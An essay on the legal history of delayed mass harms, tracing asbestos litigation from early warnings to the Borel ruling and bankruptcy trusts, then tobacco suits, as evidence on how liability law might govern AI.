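# How long courts take to hold makers responsible for delayed and widespread harms, and what that means for AI

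## What is being timed, and from what starting point?

Liability law makes people and firms pay for harm they have done to others. An injured person sues and collects money if the court agrees that the defendant caused the injury. Lawyers call this ex post liability, from the Latin for "afterwards", because the duty to pay arises only once the harm has happened. Most countries also control danger through ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a firm must meet before or while it carries on an activity, whether or not the activity has hurt anyone. Examples include a licence for a new medicine and a limit on factory dust.

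One proposal for governing artificial intelligence is to rely mainly on lawsuits and let judges work out the rules case by case. Asbestos, tobacco and several other older products offer some evidence on how that might go, since they injured large numbers of people and courts eventually made the manufacturers pay. Measuring how long the courts took requires choosing a starting event and an ending event, and the starting event is harder to choose.

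### How lawsuits control risk, in theory

Suppose one in ten thousand of a firm's ladders collapses, causing $200,000 worth of injury each time. A stronger hinge would prevent the collapses and cost $5 a ladder. If nobody can make the firm pay for the injuries, the hinge is an expense with no return. If every injured customer can sue and collect in full, each weak ladder costs the firm an expected $20 in damages, so fitting the hinge saves it $15. The firm, which knows its own product best, can work this out itself, so no inspector has to know anything about hinges.

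This calculation works only if injured people sue and can prove their case, the firm still exists and has the money, and its managers care about damages it may not have to pay until after they retire. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a briefing for the US Congress, lists at least three purposes of tort law: compensating people for injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it. Delay weakens some of these purposes more than others. A payment forty years late still compensates anyone alive to receive it, but it affects the choice of hinge only if the managers expected it.

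The USC Law Library's *Tort Law Research Guide* defines a tort as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can obtain a remedy, usually money. Much of tort law is common law, which judges develop case by case, rather than statutes, which legislatures pass. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even without carelessness. Product liability is a manufacturer's or seller's liability for injuries its product causes to the buyer or anyone else.

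A claimant who sues for negligence must show four things:

- **Duty:** the firm owed her a duty of care, as a ladder maker does to anyone likely to climb its ladders.
- **Breach:** the firm fell short of that duty, perhaps by skipping a test that competent makers run.
- **Causation:** the breach caused her injury.
- **Damage:** she suffered a loss that a court can put a price on.

When the injury is a disease, causation has two parts. General causation is proof that the product can cause that kind of illness, and specific causation is proof that it caused the claimant's illness.

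In a strict product liability claim, the claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove negligence, as the Congressional Research Service explains. American courts moved quickly to this standard in the 1960s. Before that, according to *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, an injured buyer could claim breach of warranty, which covered only repair or replacement, or try to prove negligence, which was difficult. So a worker who fell ill in 1935 faced a harder case than one who fell ill in 1970, and part of the delay in the oldest cases is time that passed before the law changed. But from the 1980s, many US states passed statutes limiting what claimants can recover, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) notes.

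### Latent, hard to trace, aggregate

Three features of a harm can slow a claim, and people often run them together.

Latent harm appears long after the exposure that caused it. A child who burns in the sun may develop skin cancer in middle age. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about forty years after first exposure to asbestos, according to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001).

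Some harm is immediate and obvious but hard to trace to its source. For example, a driver who passes four building sites in a morning and then finds a nail in the tyre knows that a builder is responsible but cannot say which one.

Aggregate harm can be detected in a population but not in any identified person. Suppose a government raises the motorway speed limit and fifty more people die on the roads that year as a result. Statisticians may be able to show that there were fifty extra deaths, but nobody can tell which of the people who died would have lived under the old limit.

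In practice, a harm can have some of these features without the others. Asbestos is the main cause of mesothelioma, so a doctor can usually connect a single case to asbestos, and the harm is latent but not aggregate. But a man who handled several makers' insulation on twenty sites may not know whose fibres made him ill. Lung cancer is harder to trace to asbestos because smoking also causes it. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos alone multiplied the risk fivefold, smoking alone tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold. These figures describe groups of workers, but a court has to decide what caused one smoker's tumour.

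Each feature also obstructs a different part of the lawsuit. When harm is delayed, witnesses, records and the firm may be gone by the time anyone sues. A claimant who can't trace the harm to a particular maker has no defendant to name. When harm shows up only in aggregate, even good statistics can't prove that the product injured a particular claimant.

Cholera, by contrast, harms people within hours. When the London physician John Snow looked into an outbreak in 1854, he found that virtually all of the 83 people who had died nearby in six days had drunk from one pump in Broad Street. He recommended removing the pump, and the authorities took off its handle the next day. Snow could not explain how the water made people ill, and most of the relevant scientists rejected his theory, but the short delay and single source were enough for him to trace the deaths to the pump and get the authorities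 to act.

### Seven dates and the legal lag

Seven dates are enough to lay one product's history beside another's.

| Date | What counts |
|---|---|
| First sale | The product goes on the market |
| First credible warning | A competent observer first documents that the product is doing harm |
| Scientific consensus | Most specialists accept that the product causes the harm |
| First suit | An injured person first sues a maker |
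| First lasting win | A claimant first wins a judgment that survives appeal and leads to payment |
| General settlement | An arrangement first pays a large share of claimants, or the governments that sued for the public's costs |
| Main regulatory act or withdrawal | A government bans or tightly restricts the product, or the maker takes it off the market |

The legal lag is the number of years from the first credible warning to the first lasting win. It should be reported with the number of years from scientific consensus to that win, because a court that requires proof can hardly act before the proof exists. The other dates help show where the delay occurred. A long gap between the warning and the first suit means nobody sued, perhaps because nobody knew they had a claim, while a long gap between the first suit and the first win means people sued and lost. The date of the general settlement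 matters because the first winner may collect decades before most of the others do, and the regulatory date lets us compare courts with governments.

### Asbestos from seven starting points

The end point for asbestos is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), in which the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld a judgment for an insulation worker against several manufacturers. The starting point is much less clear. Gee and Greenberg date several events from which the count could begin.

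| Starting point | Year | Years to 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| A UK factory inspector reports that asbestos dust injures workers | 1898 | 75 |
| US and Canadian insurers have stopped covering asbestos workers | 1918 | 55 |
| First inquest and pathological examination of an asbestos worker, in England | 1924 | 49 |
| A UK government study finds the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of workers with 20 years or more in the job | 1930 | 43 |
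| A study of English factory workers finds ten times the expected lung cancer risk | 1955 | 18 |
| Researchers publish mesothelioma cases from South African mining areas | 1960 | 13 |
| Most experts accept that asbestos causes mesothelioma | 1964 | 9 |

Anyone can therefore say that the courts took 75 years or about ten, and be counting correctly.

The European Environment Agency treats the 1898 report by the inspector Lucy Deane as the first clear and credible warning about asbestos. The historian Peter Bartrip disagrees in *Too little, too late?* (1998). He grants that the factory inspectors had some early awareness of the hazard, but argues that later writers have strung together brief allusions from very long documents. Asbestos takes up fewer than six lines of the inspectorate's 536-page report for 1899, and a standard 891-page volume on dangerous trades from 1902 mentions it once. The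 British asbestos industry employed under 4,000 people in 1921, and asbestosis was easy to mistake for tuberculosis. On his account, there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s, and the government then acted quickly, introducing regulations by the end of 1931.

The error he alleges is what psychologists call hindsight bias, the tendency to see what has happened as having been obvious all along. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* recounts Baruch Fischhoff's research on it, which spanned much of thirty years. Someone who starts from a known disaster and reads backwards will find a warning in almost any archive. Even Deane's wording differs between accounts. In Gee and Greenberg's quotation, the "evil effects" of the dust had prompted the official microscopic examination. In Bartrip's transcription, they had attracted her own attention, and she mentions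 the examination separately.

Deane, however, wrote that doctors had attributed actual cases of lung injury to the work, which is more than a stray suspicion. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten men in one workroom, and nobody checked. Gee and Greenberg complain that officials ignored the early reports without ever refuting them. That seems fair, and it is compatible with most of what Bartrip says, because a credible report can still contain too little evidence to win a lawsuit.

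The short count is weak because it covers only one disease, and Borel had both asbestosis and mesothelioma. The science on mesothelioma settled in about 1964, nine years before the ruling. For asbestosis among factory workers, the government study of 1930 is the better marker, which makes the gap 43 years. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of a second volume from 2013, calls this pattern "harm expansion". Smoking, lead and radiation also turned out to cause more kinds of damage than the first one identified, so a product usually has several consensus dates. The countries also don't match, since most of the early warnings are British and the ruling is American.

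According to ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a law reporter's summary, the Fifth Circuit judges held that the makers had failed to test their products and failed to use knowledge that had been public for more than thirty years. That puts the judges' starting point before 1943.

The best starting point depends on the question. Counting from consensus measures how slowly courts act once the evidence is established. To judge whether the threat of a lawsuit protected workers, it is better to count from the first warning, because an effective threat would have led the makers to investigate instead of leaving it to others.

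### The European Environment Agency's case histories

The main comparative record of warnings and responses is a pair of volumes published by the European Environment Agency in 2001 and 2013. The first has fourteen case studies, including radiation, benzene, asbestos and the pregnancy drug DES. The agency asked each author the same four questions: when the first credible scientific warning of harm came, what regulators and others did or failed to do and when, what the costs and benefits were and who bore them, and what lessons follow. For the 2013 volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, the agency raised the number of questions to seven and sent the case studies to expert reviewers.

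None of the original four questions is about lawsuits, so the volumes cover the timing of warnings and the actions of regulators well, but most of the court dates have to come from other sources.

The agency is open about who wrote the chapters, and many of the writers had taken part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, helped to set up the first mesothelioma register and is one of the historians whom Bartrip accuses of hindsight. His co-author David Gee started the project and had earlier visited asbestos plants as a trade union safety adviser. The agency says it wanted people who had already studied their subject extensively, and that it expected them, as scientists, to be objective. That defence is reasonable for dates anyone can look up, but less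 reassuring for the judgment that a given report was "credible", which determines the length of the lag.

In all fourteen cases in the first volume, the danger proved real. The editors looked for false alarms, meaning precautions that later proved unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to submit some, but no suitable example emerged. They also offered to print the strongest half dozen from a published list of about 25 supposed health scares, but the people who had recommended the list did not take up the offer.

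In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and confirmed four: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but that result depends heavily on their definition. A case qualified only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. About a third of the 88 were real risks, but another third were excluded because the science was still unsettled, which does not show that those alarms were right. They also left out products that firms abandoned for fear of liability, so the four cases are no guide to how often courts have raised a false alarm.

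### Famous cases are the ones that went badly

The same difficulty affects any history of mass torts, the lawyers' term for many similar injury claims arising from one product. People write books about asbestos because it was a catastrophe. They rarely write about products whose makers fixed the problem after the first complaint, or about warnings of harm that never occurred.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a figure. Suppose a hundred products each attract one serious-sounding warning, and eighty of the warnings are mistaken. Of the twenty products that are harmful, fifteen have makers who pay within five years, and five have makers who take forty years to pay. A historian who covers only those last five, because they are famous, will report a typical lag of forty years, although the average for all twenty is just under fourteen. The history will also leave out the eighty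 mistaken warnings.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) faced this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, which asked whether Europe or the United States regulates risk more cautiously. Earlier writers had argued from prominent examples. Hammitt and his colleagues pooled published lists into 2,878 distinct risks, drew 100 at random, and scored how strictly each side regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, neither side was significantly more cautious, though Europe moved modestly toward greater caution after about 1990. Their list came mostly from academic work on how people perceive risks, so it isn't neutral either, but it is much better than a handful of scandals.

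Doing the same for legal lag would require a random sample of harmful products and the seven dates for each. Without that, the well-known cases can show how long the delay can get and which steps took up the time, but not how often a delay that long occurs.

The average lag is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only products for which some claimant eventually won. If a product harmed people but every suit failed or nobody ever sued, it is left out, although that is the worst outcome for the injured person. Such a product should be recorded as "no win yet", with the number of years so far.

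## How long did asbestos take?

Seventy-five years passed between Lucy Deane's report of 1898 and the judgment for Clarence Borel. The lawsuit took the last four. The obstacles to a lawsuit changed over the seventy-one years before Borel's lawyer filed.

### What doctors found, 1898 to 1964

Other warnings followed Deane's. In 1906 a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, as Gee and Greenberg recount, but a British government inquiry that year left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. British inspectors looked again in 1917 and found no new evidence. In the United States, doctors reported X-ray changes in 15 people exposed to asbestos in 1918, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*.

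Much stronger evidence came in the 1920s. In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke published the case of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of an asbestos factory in Rochdale. Her doctor said he saw ten or twelve such cases a year. The British government study of 1930 probably understated the damage, because it examined only people still at work. American specialists knew as much within a few years. An expert witness in Borel's case spoke of "dozens and dozens" of articles from before 1935, and the makers' own expert agreed that the danger had been fairly common knowledge in the 1930s.

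Most of this research concerned factories. The men who cut and fitted insulation on ships and in refineries breathed the dust too, but evidence about them came more slowly, partly because asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In 1945 American researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men had done the job for less than ten years, so the study was unlikely to find many cases even if the work was dangerous.

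The link to lung cancer took longer to establish. American doctors found a lung tumour in a man with asbestosis in 1935, but few people paid attention, as the epidemiologist Richard Doll recalled in his lecture *Pott and the prospects for prevention*. Doll settled the question in 1955 with a study of 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Eleven died of lung cancer, where national rates predicted 0.8. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review, repeats these figures. Directors of Turner Brothers, the firm that had asked Doll to do the study, tried to suppress it. Germany had been compensating asbestos workers for lung cancer since 1943, but Britain didn't start until some thirty years after Doll's paper.

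Mesothelioma came to light in South Africa. C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in Kimberley, noticed that some patients he was treating for tuberculosis did not improve, and that all of them came from the direction of the asbestos mines. He and the pathologist J. C. Wagner traced the histories of 47 people with the cancer and found earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of them. Some had played on the waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published the findings in 1960. They were alarming because a few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

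Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, then supplied the missing evidence on insulation workers. The companies refused to give him their records, so he used the trade union's. Of 392 men with 20 years or more in the trade, 339 had asbestosis, and the lung cancer rate was seven times normal. He published in 1964, the same year that Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, first put a warning on its packages.

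### Why almost nobody sued

People who fell ill working in asbestos factories were covered by workers' compensation law. It gives an employee injured at work a set payment without requiring proof that anyone was careless, and in exchange the employee loses the right to sue the employer. Because their employer was also the maker, factory workers could not sue the maker. The payments could be tiny. Turner Brothers, for example, paid the widows of workers with asbestosis £1 a week, on terms that had barely changed since the 1930s.

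A few workers sued anyway. FindLaw mentions a 1929 suit against Johns-Manville, but little information about it survives. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) found only one suit that reached an appeal court before 1970, a case from 1936. The company settled most compensation claims quietly.

Insulation workers were in a different position. Most worked for contractors rather than for the makers, so they could sue the makers. Ward Stephenson, a Texas lawyer, brought the first such case for an insulator named Claude Tomplait. He began with a compensation claim in 1961 (Bartocci, 2023, *Confirmation of Asbestos Hazards Sparks Widespread Litigation*). The state board took a year to refuse it, and the insurers eventually settled for $7,500. On 10 December 1966 Stephenson sued eleven makers in federal court. Six remained by the end, and five of them settled for $15,000 each.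 The sixth, Fibreboard, went to trial in May 1969, and the jury found in its favour a week later, according to *Asbestos Litigation Service*, an account by the law firm Kazan, McClain, Satterley, Lyons, Greenwood & Oberman. The makers' settlements totalled $75,000, nearly as much as the damages in Borel's case, but they set no precedent for later claimants.

Time limits were another obstacle. Texas allowed two years to sue for personal injury after the right to sue arose. If that right arose on the day a worker breathed the dust, an insulator who started in 1936 had to sue by 1938, decades before he could know he was ill. Under the "discovery rule", the time limit starts when the claimant knows of the injury, or reasonably should. The US Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1949 for a locomotive fireman with silicosis, another dust disease, but under a federal law covering railway workers.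 Carrington (2007) writes in *Asbestos Lessons* that American courts began interpreting their time limits this way only after 1960. Texas had accepted the principle in a medical case by 1967.

A worker's own conduct could also defeat a negligence claim. If he had been careless about his own safety, he could recover nothing. If he had understood the danger and kept working, he had accepted the risk, so an insulator who knew enough to sue could lose because of that knowledge.

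### What *Borel* changed

Borel insulated pipes and boilers from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. At the end of a day he blew the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and the other men believed that it dissolved in the lungs. In 1964 a doctor examining him for an insurance policy told him that his X-rays were cloudy and advised him to avoid the dust. Doctors diagnosed asbestosis early in 1969. He took a compensation award in July, and in October Stephenson sued eleven makers for him. Surgeons removed his right lung in February 1970 and found mesothelioma. He died before the trial, and his widow continued the case.

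In 1971 the jury found four of the six remaining makers negligent. It also found Borel negligent, which defeated the negligence claim under Texas law at the time. His widow still won because the jury held all six makers strictly liable, and the Texas Supreme Court had ruled in 1967, in a case about adulterated kerosene, that a user's failure to discover a defect is no defence to strict liability. She would probably have lost on the same facts four years earlier.

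The makers appealed on nearly every point. They argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. The Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge, which means keeping up with published science and testing its own product, not waiting for others "to sound the hue and cry". None of the six had ever tested how insulation dust affected the workers, or checked whether their exposure exceeded the limits that industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947. The makers also argued that the contractors should have warned the workers. The court held that a seller must warn in a way likely to reach the person at risk, even if the product passes through others first.

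The harder issue was how to hold six companies responsible for one pair of lungs. Borel had used many brands over 33 years, and no doctor could tell which fibres had done the damage. The judges reasoned in steps:

1. Asbestosis is cumulative, so each exposure can add injury.
2. Borel had handled the products of all six makers many times.
3. A jury could therefore find that each maker had caused some of the harm.
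4. Nobody could divide the harm into shares, so the law treated it as a single injury.
5. Each maker was liable for all of it unless it could show what part it had caused.

The six makers were jointly and severally liable, which meant Borel's widow could collect all the unpaid damages from any one of them. Damages totaled $79,436, and four makers had settled for $20,902, which left $58,534. Under a Texas rule from 1930, she would have had to prove how much of the harm each maker caused or recover nothing, even though everyone agreed that each had caused some. The Texas Supreme Court had dropped that rule in 1952, in a case about two broken pipelines that spilled oil and salt water into a landowner's lake. Two makers objected that Borel was exposed to their products only after 1962 and 1966, too late to have caused the disease. The judges replied that the latent period varies and that late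 exposure could have made his disease worse.

Step 2 depended on Borel's memory. He had prepared cards listing the products he had used, with places and dates, and the jury saw them. A claimant who could not remember brands would have struggled with this step.

The makers argued that he had sued too late because he must have caught the disease long before 1969. The judges held that the time limit ran from the compensation award and that, even if it had not, the discovery rule would have made the claim timely. They ruled on 10 September 1973, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1974.

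### What the companies had written down

Stephenson won *Borel* with published science. The internal papers came out later, and Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a Reuters investigation, describes how. Ron Motley, a South Carolina lawyer, was losing asbestos cases because defence lawyers persuaded juries that the companies had only recently learned of the danger. In 1978 he found an evidence log from another worker's suit in a public court file in Newark. It led him to the correspondence of Sumner Simpson, who had been president of Raybestos-Manhattan, the second largest asbestos producer. (Calhoun and Hiller date the discovery to 1977.)

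In 1935 Simpson wrote to a lawyer at another company that the less they said about asbestos, the better. The general counsel of Johns-Manville told him that the firms' interests "are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". The companies kept unfavourable studies out of the trade journal *Asbestos*. They paid for research at the Saranac Laboratories in New York State under a contract that let the funders decide whether to publish the results. Johns-Manville also withheld X-ray results from its workers, and the outside doctor for one of its plants reportedly did not know until 1972 that the plant used asbestos.

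Liability may have encouraged some of this. Calhoun and Hiller argue that the threat of lawsuits can lead managers to hide what they know, and the stated purpose of much of the industry's research was to defeat claims.

After Motley shared the papers, Congress held hearings and workers won more cases. Finding such papers would be harder today. In 1984 the Supreme Court made it easier for judges to keep pre-trial evidence confidential, and since 2000 the federal rules have told parties not to file most of it with the court. Reuters looked at 115 of the largest mass torts of the previous twenty years and found that judges had sealed health and safety information in about half.

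### Bankruptcy, trusts and the cost

*Borel* made it possible for other claimants to win, but each still had to prove a separate case. A Texas trial judge tried to treat its findings as binding on the makers in later suits, and the Fifth Circuit reversed him in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982). Even so, new suits against Johns-Manville rose from 159 in 1976 to 792 in 1978, by Calhoun and Hiller's count. The company's insurers declined to renew its cover in 1976, so it had to pay claims and legal costs itself.

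In August 1982 the company, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy while it was profitable and held more than $2 billion in assets. The filing halted the lawsuits. Under the eventual plan, Manville set up a trust to take over all asbestos claims, including those of people who had not yet fallen ill, and the company stayed in business free of those claims. Bartocci puts the trust's fund at $2.5 billion. The trust began paying in 1988.

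Lawyers for the injured called the bankruptcy an escape because a solvent company had used it to cut what it owed. Calhoun and Hiller defend it, arguing that the first people to sue would otherwise have taken money that later victims needed. That argument is strong for a latent disease, where many victims do not yet know they will have a claim, but the bankruptcy did not make the fund large enough to pay everyone in full. A trust typically sets a value for each disease and pays a percentage of it. If it values a case at $200,000 and pays ten per cent, the claimant gets $20,000.

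Other companies followed, and more than 60 trusts now exist. They had paid out over $30 billion by 2019. More recently, some solvent firms have tried to move their asbestos liabilities into new subsidiaries and put only the subsidiaries into bankruptcy.

*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), from the research institute RAND, is the best accounting of the whole system. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims against at least 8,400 defendants, and businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion. Claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, an average of roughly $40,000 each, while the defence cost 31 cents and the claimants' own lawyers and related costs took 27. Payments varied widely. Nine in ten new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and many of those claimants could still carry on their daily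 lives. By mid-2004, at least 73 companies had gone bankrupt and claimants were suing firms in 75 of the 83 government-classified industries. Many of these firms were only loosely connected with asbestos, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that liability spread so widely deters anyone.

Claimants are still filing asbestos suits in US courts, with 4,244 in 2025, up 5.8% on 2024 and the third yearly rise in a row, according to Legal Newsline. A record 1,714 of these suits were for lung cancer (Rodgers, 2026, *Asbestos-Linked Lung Cancer Claims Hit a Record High*). Mesothelioma, however, is becoming less common in the United States. New cases fell by 4% in 2022, according to Mondaq's *Snapshot of Recent Trends in Asbestos Litigation* (2025). In Europe, Gee and Greenberg cited a 1999 forecast of some 250,000 cases over the following 35 years, and asbestos cancers were killing around 3,000 people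 a year in Britain in the mid-1990s. Nearly all of these people inhaled the fibres long before the bans.

### Did regulators move any sooner?

Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931, 42 years before *Borel*. They covered only parts of manufacturing, so they did not protect insulation workers, and the authorities brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also provided compensation for asbestosis, and some British workers received it decades before an American insulator could win in court. The United States set its first national workplace limits under its new safety law in 1972, one year before *Borel*, while unions and Selikoff were pressing for them.

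Bans came much later, with France banning asbestos in 1997 and Britain adopting a full ban in 1998 that took effect the next year. European Union countries had until 2005. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965, when most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared the country some 34,000 victims.

In the United States, the courts delayed the regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency banned asbestos in 1989, but in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the same court that had decided *Borel*, struck down the ban. In March 2024 the agency issued a narrower rule against the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. Industry groups argued that the rule went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026. Judge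 Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that no challenger had shown standing, which requires proof that the rule injures them in a way a court can put right. The rule therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it is sound. The lawyer Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

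### Where the seventy-five years went

The courts handled the case reasonably quickly, despite the common complaint that they were slow. It took four years to get from filing to an appeal judgment, with eleven defendants and a novel disease claim. Courts can decide only the disputes that people bring, and hardly anyone brought this kind of claim for most of the period.

The 32-year delay from 1898 to 1930 was mostly due to the disease's latency and the limited science that resulted. Sick workers left the industry, so inspectors no longer saw them. More curiosity in 1906 might have shortened the delay considerably, but a claimant in 1910 would have had very little evidence to put before a jury.

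Latency explains much less of the delay after the mid-1930s. By then, some insulation workers had asbestosis and researchers had published work on its cause. Latency does help explain why so many claims arrived together in the 1970s and 1980s, since 4.5 million Americans had worked in shipyards during the Second World War.

Concealment and legal doctrine overlapped from 1930 to 1967, and their effects are hard to separate. An insulator in Texas in 1950 who had asbestosis and had read every article on it would still have had to prove negligence, show that he had not been careless himself, work out each maker's share of the harm and hope that the two-year deadline for suing had not passed. He would probably have lost. Once the rules had changed, Borel's widow won without any secret letters as evidence. That suggests doctrine did more than concealment to delay the first win. Concealment probably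 did more to keep workers from knowing they had grounds to sue, and it held back many wins after 1973, when juries still believed the companies.

Judges contributed to the delay, mostly by leaving old rules in place until the 1950s and 1960s. They changed those rules in cases about pipelines, kerosene and a locomotive fireman, and an asbestos claimant had to wait for all of those changes. Finding the right claimant and hearing the case took the last six years, from 1967 to 1973.

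| Date | Asbestos |
|---|---|
| First sale | 1860s, as insulation in the United States |
| First credible warning | 1898 in Britain; 1918 in the United States |
| Scientific consensus | Asbestosis 1930; lung cancer 1955; mesothelioma 1964 |
| First suit | 1929, a worker against Johns-Manville; 1966, the first product suit by an insulation worker (*Tomplait*) |
| First lasting win | 1973 (*Borel*) |
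| General settlement | 1988, when the Manville trust began to pay |
| Main regulatory act or withdrawal | British factory rules 1931; US workplace limits 1972; British ban 1999; US ban on remaining chrysotile uses 2024 |
| Legal lag | 75 years from the first warning, or 55 from the first American one; 43 years from consensus on asbestosis, 9 from consensus on mesothelioma |

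## How long did tobacco and opioids take?

Clarence Borel's widow won even though the jury had found him careless about his own safety. Smokers and people addicted to painkillers sued within a few years of the first strong warnings, when doctors already had good evidence that cigarettes cause cancer and that opioids (morphine, heroin and related drugs) cause addiction. But the makers beat nearly all of them, largely by arguing that the users had harmed themselves.

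*Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) compares tobacco and opioid litigation. It attributes the claimants' failures mainly to Americans' tendency to blame people who knowingly take a risk, and to the companies making every suit ruinously expensive to finish.

### Forty years of cigarette cases

American adults smoked an average of 49 cigarettes a year in 1900 and more than 3,500 in 1955. A Massachusetts study linked heavy smoking with cancer in 1928, but the evidence that alarmed people came in the early 1950s. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published one of the main papers in 1950. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely read periodical in the United States, ran an article about the research titled "Cancer by the Carton" (Rabin 2008, *Tobacco Control Strategies*). Cigarette sales slumped in 1953 and 1954.

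On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies ran a full-page statement in 448 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not injurious and promising to cooperate with public health officials. Nine weeks later Ira Lowe, a St Louis factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds, but he later dropped the case. Smokers reached the courts far sooner than asbestos workers, whose first known suit came three decades after the first warning. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking causes lung cancer, but the report did not win anyone a case.

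Estimates of how many smokers sued between 1954 and the early 1990s range from about 275 to 813. Roughly two dozen cases reached trial, and no claimant collected any money.

The tobacco companies realized early that one successful claimant would bring thousands more. By the mid-1950s lung cancer was killing more than 25,000 Americans a year, and studies attributed well over half of the deaths among men to cigarettes. The companies therefore fought every claim through every appeal, and in a 1977 memo industry leaders told their lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount".

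That policy makes financial sense even when a case costs far more to fight than to settle. Suppose a claim is worth $400,000 and costs $5 million to defeat. A company facing only that claimant should settle. But if settling would attract a thousand similar claims, it could cost the company $400 million, far more than the $5 million defense. The smoker's lawyer, who has one client, cannot spread the cost across many claims.

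The companies also drove up the other side's costs. One tobacco lawyer, adapting General Patton, wrote in a confidential memo that Reynolds had won "by making that other son-of-a-bitch spend all of his" money. Most of the spending came during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Company lawyers questioned claimants' neighbours, former spouses and childhood friends about hygiene, churchgoing and family quarrels. They questioned one expert witness for twelve days. One woman gave up after days of questions on subjects including her infertility and her adopted son's suicide.

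Meanwhile, the companies resisted requests for their own records. When they handed records over, they usually obtained a court order that barred the claimant's lawyer from sharing them with lawyers in similar cases, so each lawyer, typically working alone, had to start from nothing. Otto Pritchard sued in October 1954, went through two trials and two appeals over more than a decade, and gave up before the third trial. In another case, a law firm asked to withdraw after its costs passed $5 million.

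### Blaming the smoker

Smokers who got as far as a jury faced assumption of risk, the same defence that could defeat an insulation worker who knew about the dust. The companies argued that everybody knew smoking might cause cancer, while denying that it did. Engstrom and Rabin point out that these arguments fit together badly. But a juror could find for the company by accepting either one, because they thought the science was shaky or because they thought the smoker should have quit.

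Warning labels then helped the defence in two ways. Congress required a warning on every packet from 1966 and a firmer one under an act of 1969, which made it hard for people who kept smoking to claim they didn't know the risks. The 1969 act also limited what states could require of cigarette advertising, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that it blocked most claims that the companies should have warned smokers better. This is called preemption, meaning that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including state injury claims. Smokers could still sue over deliberate deceit, but most of the documents that would have proved it were still secret.

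The 1992 ruling came in the case of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who had sued in 1983. Company lawyers questioned her for four days. She died before the trial, and her husband continued the case. In 1988, after four months of evidence, the jury held her 80% responsible for her own illness, which left her estate with nothing, but awarded her husband $400,000. It was the first jury verdict against a cigarette company. An appeal court then ordered a retrial, and the Supreme Court allowed only part of the claim to go forward. In November 1992, a few months before the new trial was due, the family dropped the case.

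Their lawyer, Marc Edell, had spent more than $500,000 out of pocket, not counting his firm's time. The jury's verdict against the companies would not have covered his costs even if it had survived, so other lawyers had no financial reason to take the next smoker's case.

### The states sue

In 1993 and 1994, whistleblowers released internal papers on how tobacco companies had manipulated nicotine levels, hidden health risks and aimed advertising at children. In the same years, lawyers who had grown rich on asbestos cases began suing the companies.

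Some sixty law firms contributed $100,000 each to bring *Castano v. American Tobacco* in March 1994, on behalf of about 90 million smokers. They sued over addiction instead of cancer, so they did not have to prove what had caused any one smoker's tumour. A trial judge let the case proceed as a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position. In 1996 the Fifth Circuit overturned that decision because state laws differed too much for one trial.

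In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies for the money the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Because the state was suing over its own costs, the companies could not argue that it had chosen the risk of smoking. The state also hired experienced private lawyers, who would take a share of any winnings and could match the companies' spending. No court had approved such a claim before, but in 1995 judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss such claims, which allowed the states' lawyers to demand documents. By the summer of 1997 most states had sued.

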